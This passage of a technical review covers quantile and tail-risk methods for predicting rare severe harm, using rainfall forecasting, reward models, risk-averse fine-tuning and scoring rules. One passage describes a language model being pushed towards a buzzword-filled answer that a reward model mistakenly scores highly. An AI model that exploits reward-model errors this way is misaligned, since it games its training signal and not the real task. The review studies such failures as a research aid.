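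Lack of data also played some part. Adding the 83 synthetic days raised the median head's hits from 14 to 1,038 but left the 0.999 head's almost unchanged at 1,558. With 186 synthetic days, the network's overall accuracy got worse. The claim that the loss is to blame therefore fits the upper heads much better than the median head.

### Whether the rainfall quantiles were correct

The 0.999 head detected many extremes, but its predictions were still too low. In the version trained with synthetic storms, rainfall in Florida exceeded the predictions 0.43% of the time, more than four times the intended 0.1%. In California, the rate was 0.16%.

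On wet days alone, the Florida exceedance rate was about 15 times the target, but that figure overstates the error because it selects days by their outcome. About two-thirds of the Florida cases were dry. Even a perfect predictor would have all its exceedances on wet days, so its rate on those days would be about three times the target.

Najafi and colleagues gave cases above roughly the 75th percentile of rainfall six times the normal weight when they trained the three upper heads, which should have made the predictions too high. If c is the probability of rain above that cutoff for a given input, and the predicted quantile is also above the cutoff, the best prediction for the 0.999 head has an exceedance rate of 0.1% × (1 + 5c)/6. That is between 0.017% and 0.1%, well below the rate they observed. The experiment therefore changed the weighting of the data as well as the loss.

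Two common substitutes for quantile training did much worse. One trained five copies of the single-output network and took quantiles of their predictions, and the other made 30 predictions while randomly switching off parts of one network. In Florida, rainfall exceeded their estimated 0.999 quantiles about 25% of the time, rather than the intended 0.1%. Disagreement between the predictions reflects epistemic uncertainty, not how much rainfall varies. Severity predictors that use such disagreement to estimate the worst outcome could underestimate it for the same reason.

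The details of the quantile network mattered less for finding extremes. A simpler design, with one shared output layer and predictions sorted afterwards, found 29 of Florida's 75 cases above 300 mm, compared with 23 for the design with separate heads. Adding about 259,000 parameters to the 0.999 head reduced its hits above 300 mm to zero, which Najafi and colleagues attribute partly to training so many parameters on so few extreme cases.

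Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results in Florida, but most other results come from single runs. Neighbouring squares in the same storm also count as separate cases, so the 2,111 cases represent far fewer independent events.

### Measured outcomes or yes-or-no labels

In *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, Baggio and Muzy (2026) avoid the problem of the alarm level by measuring how well predictors rank cases. They forecast strong wind and heavy rain one to six hours ahead at more than 260 weather stations in southeastern France, with data from 2016 to 2018. In one method, they trained a separate network for each threshold, using only whether the outcome exceeded it. In the other, they trained a single network on the measured wind speed or rainfall to predict the parameters of a distribution, then used that distribution to calculate the chance of exceeding any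 threshold. The networks were otherwise the same.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that, given two randomly chosen cases, one above the threshold and one below it, a predictor ranks the one above higher.

| Event | Share of hours | Hours ahead | AUC, yes-or-no labels | AUC, measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Wind | 0.5% | 6 | 0.955 | 0.969 |
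| Rain | About 4% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Rain | About 0.4% | 1 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Rain | About 0.4% | 6 | 0.872 | 0.941 |

The advantage of training on measured outcomes rather than yes-or-no labels grew as events became rarer. For the rarest rain six hours ahead, the network trained on yes-or-no labels gave worse probabilities than a constant forecast of the average rate. The scores combine test days with the validation days used to decide when to stop training, but Baggio and Muzy say that the test days alone give the same ranking of methods.

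Their theory explains the pattern with a simple model in which the outcome is a predictable level plus normal noise of known size. When an event has probability p, only about a fraction p of the yes-or-no labels are positive, so the labels provide less information when the event is rarer, but every measured outcome provides information about the predictable level. For small p, the squared error from using measured outcomes, divided by the squared error from using labels, is proportional to p × log(1/p). This ratio is nearly seven times smaller for an event with a 0.1% chance than for one with a 1% chance.

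In simulations of this model, the best-performing network was trained on squared error and predicted only the mean, which was then converted into a probability using the known noise distribution. The improvement therefore came from keeping the measured outcomes, not from quantile training. An ordinary predictor of the mean may find the rare cases well if dangerous inputs raise the whole distribution of severity and the training labels record degrees of harm. The mean is a much weaker signal if dangerous inputs make only the worst outcomes worse and leave typical ones unchanged.

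Predicting a distribution also requires an assumption about its shape. Three families of distribution performed similarly for rainfall, but Baggio and Muzy caution that an unsuitable family could remove the advantage. They tested thresholds that rainfall exceeded often enough to provide many examples, so the similar performance doesn't establish that the families would agree far beyond the observed data.

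### Giving extremes more weight

Developers could also keep the squared error and give rare outcomes more weight. *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors* (Rudy and Sapsis, 2021) divides each squared error by the density of the true outcome, a measure of how common outcomes of that size are. This stops the many ordinary cases from dominating the loss, but the predictor often predicts too many extreme events, because missing one adds far more to the loss than a false alarm does.

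To penalize false alarms more heavily, Rudy and Sapsis add a second weight, the density of the true outcome divided by the density of the prediction. Suppose ordinary outcomes have a density of 0.5 and extreme ones a density of 0.0005. Under the first loss, missing an extreme has a weight of 2,000, but wrongly predicting one has a weight of only 2. The second weight raises the latter to 1,002. Rudy and Sapsis tested the losses on two simulated fluid flows and report significantly better predictions of extreme events.

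They assume that the input determines the outcome, apart from possible measurement noise. When outcomes vary for the same input, the first loss distorts the predicted mean in the same way as oversampling by outcome. In the earlier example, with severity 1,000 for one prompt in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, it raises the predicted mean from 1 to 500. This number may still be useful for ranking prompts, but it no longer estimates expected harm.

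Forecasters have used extreme quantile regression for levels with almost no examples. *Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Cai and colleagues, 2018) applied it to rainfall in the Netherlands, assuming that the tail has the same shape for all inputs. The resulting forecasts had more skill than the highest forecast in an ensemble, which is a set of runs of a numerical weather model. That is a fairly weak baseline for extreme levels. If an ensemble has 50 members and the real outcome behaves like one more member, the outcome exceeds the highest forecast about once in 51 cases, which is too often for that forecast to serve as a 0.999 quantile. Pasche and Engelke used their networks to forecast flood risk one day ahead in the Aare catchment in Switzerland.

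### From weather to harm

Rainfall networks have an advantage over most severity predictors because their inputs already contain a rough version of the answer. The Florida network takes the average rainfall over a large area and predicts how it is distributed within that area. A severity predictor given only a prompt has no comparable input, and if it is also given the response, its input still doesn't include the consequences.

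The weather experiments also have many more labels than a typical safety dataset. The land squares in Florida alone provide about 100 million training labels, though many are closely related. The same physical processes produce rain in every square, so the network can apply what it learns in one place to another, but the few extreme labels in a safety dataset may involve several unrelated kinds of harm.

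None of these experiments tests a predictor on a new kind of extreme. Najafi and colleagues trained a separate network for each region instead of training one in Florida and testing it in Texas. Baggio and Muzy assigned dates to training and testing at random, so the test days come from the same three years as the training days and have much the same weather. These tests resemble predicting an unusually bad outcome from a familiar type of medical question, not predicting the harm from the first AI agent that finds a new way to damage a computer network.

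A rain gauge and a human rater also produce different kinds of variation. If several people rate the same response, a high quantile of their ratings describes the harshest raters rather than the worst consequences. An automatic rater that always gives the same response the same score leaves no random variation to learn. When Rowland and colleagues tested a setting without random variation, learning the mean directly worked far better than learning quantiles.

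The strongest practical lesson is to record degrees of harm, since moderate cases can help a predictor recognise the conditions for severe ones. This works only if moderate and severe harm have similar causes. Even for rain, Baggio and Muzy suspect that their network was better at telling wet conditions from dry ones than heavy rain from extreme rain. A severity predictor could likewise learn to recognise conversations about self-harm or weapons without learning which of them will lead to severe harm.

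## Experiments with reward models and fine-tuning of language models

Language model researchers have mostly applied quantiles to rewards, so here the low quantiles correspond to severe harm. In the experiment closest to the question, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. It then compared the mean of that distribution with its 0.01 quantile on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

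### Scoring by a low quantile

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score u and sets the probability that a rater picks response a over response b to e^(u(a))/(e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))). A single score can't show that some raters value a response highly while others reject it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trace such disagreement to "hidden context", information that affects the label but isn't part of the predictor's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

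One version of the method predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution for each response. The probability that response a beats response b is then Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version predicts the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Both versions learn by maximising the probability of the raters' choices rather than by using the quantile loss, and the quantile is computed afterwards from the fitted distribution.

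Comparisons can reveal the spread (σ) of a response's score because they involve many different alternatives. Suppose a response wins about half of its comparisons against poor alternatives and about half against excellent ones. A large σ fits both results, but a middling score with a small σ doesn't, because the response would then nearly always beat the poor alternatives.

The training data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A predictor trained on both kinds of label isn't told which standard the rater used. In the original data, the prompt was a clue to the standard, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The relabelling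 matters for severity predictors because it made the disagreement unpredictable from the input. As with the look-alike prompts discussed earlier, a distribution is less useful when the predictor can identify the relevant circumstances.

The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often the harmful response got the higher score, and how often the same scores picked the more helpful response on the ordinary helpfulness test.

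| Training labels | Model | Score used | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
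| Both | Ten possible scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Ten possible scores | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the model with ten possible scores, switching from the mean to the 0.01 quantile cut the failures from 60 pairs to 25 without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from using the spread to penalise responses on which the two standards conflict. Training on distributions did not by itself make the predictor better at recognising harm, since the means of both distributional models did worse than the ordinary single score.

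In a made-up example of how the penalty works, a harmful response has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response ranks higher by mean. The 0.01 quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about −1.3 for the harmful response and −0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher by that measure.

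Using the normal distribution's 0.01 quantile avoided only nine more failures out of 187 than the ordinary model did, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The test also covered only reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot trained on the better scores to resist more jailbreaks, but they did not train one to check.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare outcomes, even though it uses a 0.01 quantile. After the relabelling, about half the labels followed the harmlessness standard, so low scores for harmful responses were common in training. If the two standards give clearly different scores, a 0.25 quantile would also fall among the low ones. The normal version calculates its 0.01 quantile from an assumed tail shape, so it doesn't have to learn what happens in one case out of a hundred.

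### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons have a deeper weakness as labels for severe harm: they record which response is worse but not by how much. Suppose response A is harmless to 99 readers in 100 and has severity 10,000 for the remaining one, while response B has severity 1 for everyone. If each label reflects what happened to one reader, A is rated better in 99% of comparisons, although its average severity is 100 times B's. Lowering the 10,000 to 2 would leave every comparison unchanged.

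Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income customers. Most customers would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the model learns to leave it out, even though the few who need the information lose a great deal. They also prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, such as a user's income, no method can always recover the correct order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Predicting a distribution doesn't remove this limit, because the comparison labels don't record how much better one response is than another.

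Regression on numerical ratings doesn't have this problem, because in the same setting squared error recovers the average utility of each response. A developer who wants to predict severity therefore needs ratings or measured consequences, which also allow training with the quantile loss.

### Quantile training on ratings

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied the quantile loss directly to ratings. Its Quantile Reward Model takes features from a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had already been trained as a reward model. Dorka fitted 19 linear models, one for each quantile level from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. Each of the resulting 361 models was trained on at most 60,000 ratings.

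A second network takes only the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The model's final quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level. Dorka trained this network on comparisons, using the average of the 19 final quantiles as the score. The benchmark results below also use this average, so they test an estimate of the mean that is biased by omitting the levels above 0.95 and below 0.05.

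The most informative comparison is with ArmoRM, an earlier, similarly designed reward model that predicts one number per attribute. The benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile Reward Model | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
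| Bradley–Terry model that supplied the features | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

The quantile model did slightly better than ArmoRM overall but slightly worse on safety, the only category where it fell behind. Dorka suspects that quantile training handles conflicting labels better, which could explain the overall gain. The much larger gain over the Bradley–Terry model isn't evidence for the quantile loss in particular, because ArmoRM achieved nearly all of it while predicting only one number per attribute.

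The labels may partly explain the weaker safety score. Only one of the 19 attributes is explicitly about safety, and it is a yes-or-no label. The true quantiles of such a label can't distinguish between small risks, so any response with less than a 5% chance of being labeled unsafe should get a perfect 1 at all 19 quantile levels. However, Dorka's linear models may not match the true quantiles, and he didn't test this explanation.

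Combining the attributes' quantiles level by level also hides conflicts between attributes. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and both attributes have equal weight. Every final quantile is then 0.5, the same as for a response that scores 0.5 on both. A mixture of the two attributes' distributions would instead put half the probability at 0 and half at 1. In the jailbreak experiment, this kind of conflict produced the spread that made the low quantile useful. The Quantile Reward Model can represent disagreement among ratings of one attribute, but not conflict between a response's helpfulness and its harmfulness.

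Dorka then used the reward model to train two language models by reinforcement learning. The first was trained on the average reward, and the second on the average of −e^(−λr) over the 19 predicted quantiles r, where a larger λ puts more emphasis on low rewards. With λ = 5, an equal chance of a reward of 0 or 1 counts the same as a guaranteed reward of 0.14, although its mean is 0.5. By the end of training, the second model's responses had higher predicted quantiles than the first's at levels 0.05 to 0.25, while the two models' average rewards were similar.

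Dorka concludes from this result that the second model produces fewer extremely poor responses. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment mainly confirms that training raised the quantities it optimised. Neither people nor a separate model judged whether the responses were less harmful. All ratings were also scaled from 0 to 1, which rules out a heavy tail, and the lowest quantile level predicted was 0.05. A response with a 1% chance of a reward of 0 and a 99% chance of 0.9 has a reward of 0.9 at all 19 levels, so no choice of λ would penalise the rare bad outcome.

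Checking automatic scores against human ratings matters most at the extremes. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that automatic scorers may disagree with human raters about exactly the toxic or humiliating outputs that developers want to control. They use human annotations to calibrate an automatic scorer, and their guarantee covers any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, including CVaR. A similar calibration would have made the claim about extremely poor responses much more convincing.

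### Turning a distribution into one score

Reinforcement learning still requires a single number for each response, so the developer has to choose how to summarise the predicted distribution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a pessimistic summary by imagining an adversary who can make low rewards more likely but is penalised for moving away from the predicted distribution. The resulting score is −β × log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over the predicted distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The score ranks distributions in the same order as Dorka's formula with λ = 1/β.

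If eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 0.6. With β = 1, the pessimistic score is about 0.18, and with β = 0.1 it is about −0.84, close to the lowest score. For normally distributed scores, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty grows with the variance.

The formula fails for heavy-tailed severities. If reward is minus severity and severity follows a power law, the average of e^(−r/β) is infinite for every β, so any response with such a tail scores minus infinity. In a theoretical paper, Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based measures such as CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards. Quantiles have a clear advantage here, because a high quantile of severity stays finite even when CVaR is infinite.

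In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with the quantile loss on many evenly spaced quantile levels. They use only the median as the reward and treat the width of an interval between two quantiles as a measure of how unreliable that reward is. They determine from held-out labels how wide the intervals must be to contain about 90% of the true rewards.

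The width affects training through the GRPO method. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The paper gives an example with four responses, in which a concise, useful answer gets a reward of 8 and a repetitive answer full of bold text and buzzwords mistakenly gets 20. The group average is 9, so the standardised values are −0.15 for the useful answer and +1.66 for the repetitive one, and training moves the model towards using buzzwords.

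The proposed correction multiplies each response's value by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance of true quality within the group and N is the noise variance implied by the response's interval. If S is 4, a response with N = 1 keeps 80% of its value, and one with N = 36 keeps 10%.

This correction is poorly suited to rare severe harm because it shrinks negative values as much as positive ones. It treats a response that might be catastrophic as uninformative, so the language model receives little pressure to avoid it. Scoring by a low quantile of reward would push the model away from that response.

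The interval can also miss the tail entirely, because the method selects the shortest range that contains enough of the outcomes. If a response leads to severity 0 in 95% of cases and severity 3 in the other 5%, the shortest 90% range contains only 0. The median is also 0, so the response looks harmless and reliably rated.

Pan and colleagues also want to protect training when the language model starts producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but the spread of predicted quantiles isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that large shifts during training could make their intervals unreliable.

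The main experiments measure prediction on three fixed datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, where the label is a severity level. The researchers measure each method's errors only on the half of the test cases that the method rates as most certain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error was 0.013 for their method and 0.042 for the best competitor. A predictor without uncertainty estimates, tested on random halves, had an error of 0.173.

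The half of cases with the most certain predictions seems to have covered a range of severities, not just harmless cases that are easy to predict. The published squared error and share of variance explained (98.5%) together imply that severity in this half had a variance of about 0.9, compared with about 1.2 in the random halves. But the results don't show how well the method did on the most severe cases, or on the half it set aside, where a safety team would most need help. According to the abstract, the method also reduces exploitation of errors in the reward model, but the paper's conclusion leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

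### Changing what the language model optimises

Other researchers keep an ordinary reward model and change the language model's training objective instead. Their methods give each response one score and use the spread of scores over many prompts and responses, whereas the distributional reward models in the experiments above predict a spread of possible rewards for a single response. If the reward model mistakenly gives a dangerous response a mild score, the response falls outside the worst-scoring fraction, and the new objective has no effect on it.

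The case for changing the objective is that good responses can offset terrible ones in an average. Suppose one language model gets a reward of 1 on 99 responses and −50 on the hundredth, while another always gets 0.4. The first has the higher average, at 0.49, but its reward on the worst 1% of responses is −50, compared with 0.4 for the second.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a language model to raise its average reward on the worst fraction of responses, which is CVaR with the sign reversed. Training starts with all the responses so that the model first learns to produce good text, not merely inoffensive text. The paper reports that the resulting models were more cautious on negative or toxic prompts than conventionally trained models, and also performed better over all prompts. The second result is unexpected because, if performance means average reward,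 ideal training on the average would do at least as well as training on the worst cases. The gain would then have to come from a better training process.

Scarce data limits this method too. If dangerous responses occur once in 100,000, nearly every batch of 1,000 contains none, so training improves the worst ordinary responses. That may or may not help with the dangerous ones.

The right degree of caution also depends on the application. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for a range of CVaR levels, so users can choose how risk-averse it is at run time. This avoids training a separate model for each level, much as a quantile network that takes τ as an input avoids a separate output for each quantile.

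*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets developers request an improvement at any quantile of the reward, or at several quantiles of different rewards. The method enforces these requests by adding terms to the reward. This works because a quantile constraint is also a constraint on a probability. Requiring the 0.01 quantile of reward to be at least c means allowing at most about 1% of responses to fall below c, and a suitable penalty on each of those responses can enforce that limit. Unlike a CVaR objective, such a constraint does not depend on how far below c the responses fall. The paper reports significantly better quality in the targeted tails of conversation and code-generation tasks, with overall performance maintained.

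Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) converts each reward to its rank among the original model's responses to the same prompt. Despite its name, it does not predict quantiles of harm or focus on the tail.

### Comparing whole distributions of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results for methods of this kind. It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. Safe RLHF then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The paper's method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of cost distributions.

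Under first-order stochastic dominance, one cost distribution is better than another if none of its quantiles is higher. RAD measures progress towards this by subtracting the new model's cost quantile from the original model's at each level and averaging the positive differences over all levels. Training must raise this average to at least 10. Developers can weight the levels as they like, and putting all the weight on the highest levels makes the method target CVaR.

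The average includes only positive differences, so the constraint can be satisfied even when the tail gets worse. If the new model's cost is lower by 12 at 99% of the levels and higher by 500 at the top 1%, the average is 11.9 and the constraint is satisfied. Before the smoothing that RAD applies, levels at which the new model is worse also contribute nothing to the gradient, so the constraint does not directly train the model to improve at those levels. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no level gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that this condition is typically close to being met by the end of training.

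The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using seven ways of weighting the levels and three random seeds for each. The first column of results in the table gives the share of responses that the cost model used in training rated as safe, on test prompts similar to the training data. The other columns give results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training. For these prompts, GPT-4o-mini compared each RAD model's response with one from Safe RLHF and picked the less harmful, or declared a tie.

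| Weighting of the cost quantiles | Safe responses, by the cost model | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Around a single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear increase | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Power increase | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential increase | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
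| Wang distortion, a weighting from insurance | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on the first measure, compared with 55% for the model before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from adding a harm constraint. Whether the constraint applied to the average harm or to its distribution made a smaller difference.

On HarmBench, equal weighting did slightly worse than Safe RLHF, so comparing whole distributions didn't help by itself. Most versions that emphasised the tail did better. Power weighting was the clearest case, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%, with standard deviations across seeds of 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. For CVaR, the difference between wins and losses was less than 4 points, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6, so it could easily be noise.

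The weightings also rank differently on the two tests. The CVaR version had the most safe responses according to the cost model but only a small lead on HarmBench. The version centred on a single quantile had the fewest safe responses according to the cost model but one of the larger leads on HarmBench. This is a reason to distrust any tail result that relies only on the model used in training, as Dorka's does.

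The CVaR version, which emphasises the tail, produced less harm in the tail than Safe RLHF but more harm on average, as scored by the cost model. Its responses also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot, but it shows that reducing harm in the tail does not necessarily reduce average harm.

None of these figures measures severe harm directly. A win on HarmBench means that one response was less harmful than the other, whether they differed by a rude phrase or a working recipe for a weapon. The cost model was also trained on comparisons, so responses in the upper quantiles of its scores are those that nearly always look worse than others. The scores may therefore greatly understate how much worse the most extreme responses are.

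### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments trains the same harm predictor on the same labels, once for the mean and once for quantiles, and then tests both versions on rare severe inputs. The jailbreak experiment has the closest test, but its models learned from comparisons without the quantile loss, and harmful responses were common in its data. Dorka's model and ArmoRM are the closest to a matched pair of predictors, but RewardBench tests the average score on pairs of responses, and the two models may differ in more than their loss. Pan and colleagues use the quantile loss on severity labels, but they report errors only for the cases that are easiest for each method.

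A direct test would take fairly little work, because Dorka's approach keeps the language model frozen and trains only small output layers, and PKU-SafeRLHF already contains graded severity labels. Researchers could fit one layer to the mean, another to high quantiles and a third to the probability of each severity level, all on the same features. They could remove the severe examples of one kind of harm from the training data and see which layer ranks those examples highest when all three raise the same number of false alarms. The third layer is essential because severity levels are discrete, so a predictor of their probabilities might beat both the others. The test would show whether a predictor recognises unfamiliar severe cases, but because the severity scale has a top level, it would not show whether the predictor can forecast harm worse than anything in its labels.

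## Testing a tail predictor when extreme cases are scarce

Suppose a developer tests a predicted 0.999 quantile on 1,000 new cases. If the prediction is correct, the chance that no outcome exceeds it is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If outcomes exceed it three times as often as they should, the chance of seeing none is still 0.997^1000, or 5%. A test without exceedances is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is good. It also can't rule out that the predictor sets the quantile far too high for every prompt, since outcomes would then never exceed it.

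### How many cases a test needs

To tell a correct 0.999 quantile from one with three times too many exceedances, the developer needs about 5,300 cases. The correct predictor then has 5.3 exceedances on average and the bad one 15.9. If the developer rejects any predictor with ten or more, the chance of a wrong verdict is just under 5% in both directions. Smaller errors take far more cases to detect:

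| Actual exceedance rate | Cases needed, 0.99 quantile | Cases needed, 0.999 quantile | Cases needed, 0.9999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 60 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 times too high | 530 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 2 times too high | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.5 times too high | 5,400 | 54,000 | 540,000 |

These figures assume independent cases. Twenty messages from one conversation, or twenty rewordings of one prompt, provide less evidence than twenty unrelated cases. An exceedance count also doesn't measure how far outcomes exceed the prediction, and it can't show which of two predictors with correct exceedance rates is better at distinguishing dangerous prompts. Developers compare the predictors' average scores to find that out.

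### What a score can reward truthfully

A score is a fair basis for comparison only if the true value has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if the true value is the unique best prediction under some score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, review which quantities are elicitable. The mean is elicitable with squared error as the score, and quantiles are with the quantile loss, but the variance and CVaR are not elicitable.

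No score can make the true CVaR the unique best prediction for every system, as a mixture of two systems shows. Suppose every outcome in one system has severity 10, while another system has severity 20 in 0.5% of cases and 0 in the rest. The CVaR for the worst 1% is 10 in both. If such a score existed, a prediction of 10 would have the lowest expected score in each system. It would then also have the lowest expected score in an equal mixture of the two, because the mixture's expected score is the average of theirs. But the worst 1% of the mixture is one-quarter severity 20 and three-quarters severity 10, so its CVaR is 12.5 rather than 10.

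As in training, the solution is to score CVaR together with the quantile where its tail begins. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that this pair is elicitable.

### Tail errors that average scores miss

Adding a second quantity doesn't make the tail exponent elicitable. If a small share of outcomes comes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and the rest from one with α = 3, the exponent of the whole is 1.1, however small the share. Suppose a score could elicit the exponent. A prediction of 3 would then have a better expected score than 1.1 if all outcomes came from the α = 3 distribution, and a worse one if they all came from the α = 1.1 distribution. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the share, so at some share in between they are equal. But the true exponent at that share is 1.1, so a prediction of 1.1 should score strictly better, which means no such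 score exists. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove, under mild conditions, that no finite set of elicitable quantities determines the exponent.

A predictor could instead report a whole distribution. A proper scoring rule is a score for distributions whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. A popular example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

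Here F(z) is the predicted probability that severity is at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual severity y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Engression uses this score as its training loss.

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under every proper scoring rule, and for any true distribution, a forecast with a heavier tail than the truth can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score, provided that the predictor is allowed to report heavier tails. Mixing a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one produces such a forecast.

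The opposite error, leaving out a real heavy tail, can be just as hard to detect with the CRPS. Suppose severities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, except that one outcome in 10,000 comes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 that starts at 1,000. These rare outcomes account for about half of the average severity, but a forecast that omits them has an expected CRPS only about 0.001% worse than a perfect forecast's.

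Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules at once doesn't avoid the problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that small differences in expected score don't imply similar tails for recent neural networks that predict distributions.

Scores can still detect some tail errors under the theorem. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the actual outcome, heavily penalizes the forecast in the example once a rare outcome occurs. An outcome of 1,000 adds 1,000 to its total score. But about 90% of test sets of 1,000 cases contain no such outcome, and in those the forecast without the heavy tail scores slightly better than the perfect one. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that practitioners often want the exponent only to estimate a high quantile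 or CVaR, which scores can assess. This is a good reason to judge severity predictors by a stated quantile, such as the 0.999 quantile, rather than by the shape of the tail.

### Judging only the disasters

Most test cases provide little information about the tail, so a developer might test a predictor only on cases that ended badly. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this rewards predictors that always predict disaster. In their simulation, each outcome is a predictable part plus random noise with twice its variance. The perfect forecast gives the predictable part, and the "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it.

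| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Same value for every case | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst across all 10,000 cases, but the best on the cases with the highest outcomes. Those outcomes are high partly because of bad luck, which no forecast could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect disappears when the inputs predict the outcome well, because luck then plays little part.

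Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores let its coefficients and volatility change over time. When they scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters, it scored worse in every comparison than a simpler version with fixed coefficients and volatility. All four models also appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

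Any review that starts from known incidents has this bias. If a company collects 200 conversations that ended in serious harm and checks which predictor gave them the highest severities, a predictor that rates everything as catastrophic will come out best. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have an incentive to exaggerate, since nobody checks their false alarms. Incident reviews can still show what a predictor missed, but comparing predictors also requires the ordinary cases. The area under the ROC curve uses both serious and ordinary cases, and adding 2.5 to every prediction doesn't improve it, because the ranking stays the same.

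A developer can still select cases by their inputs or predictions without biasing the test. For example, a developer can examine all cases with a predicted 0.999 quantile above 100. If the predictor is correct, harm should exceed the predicted quantile in 0.1% of these cases too.

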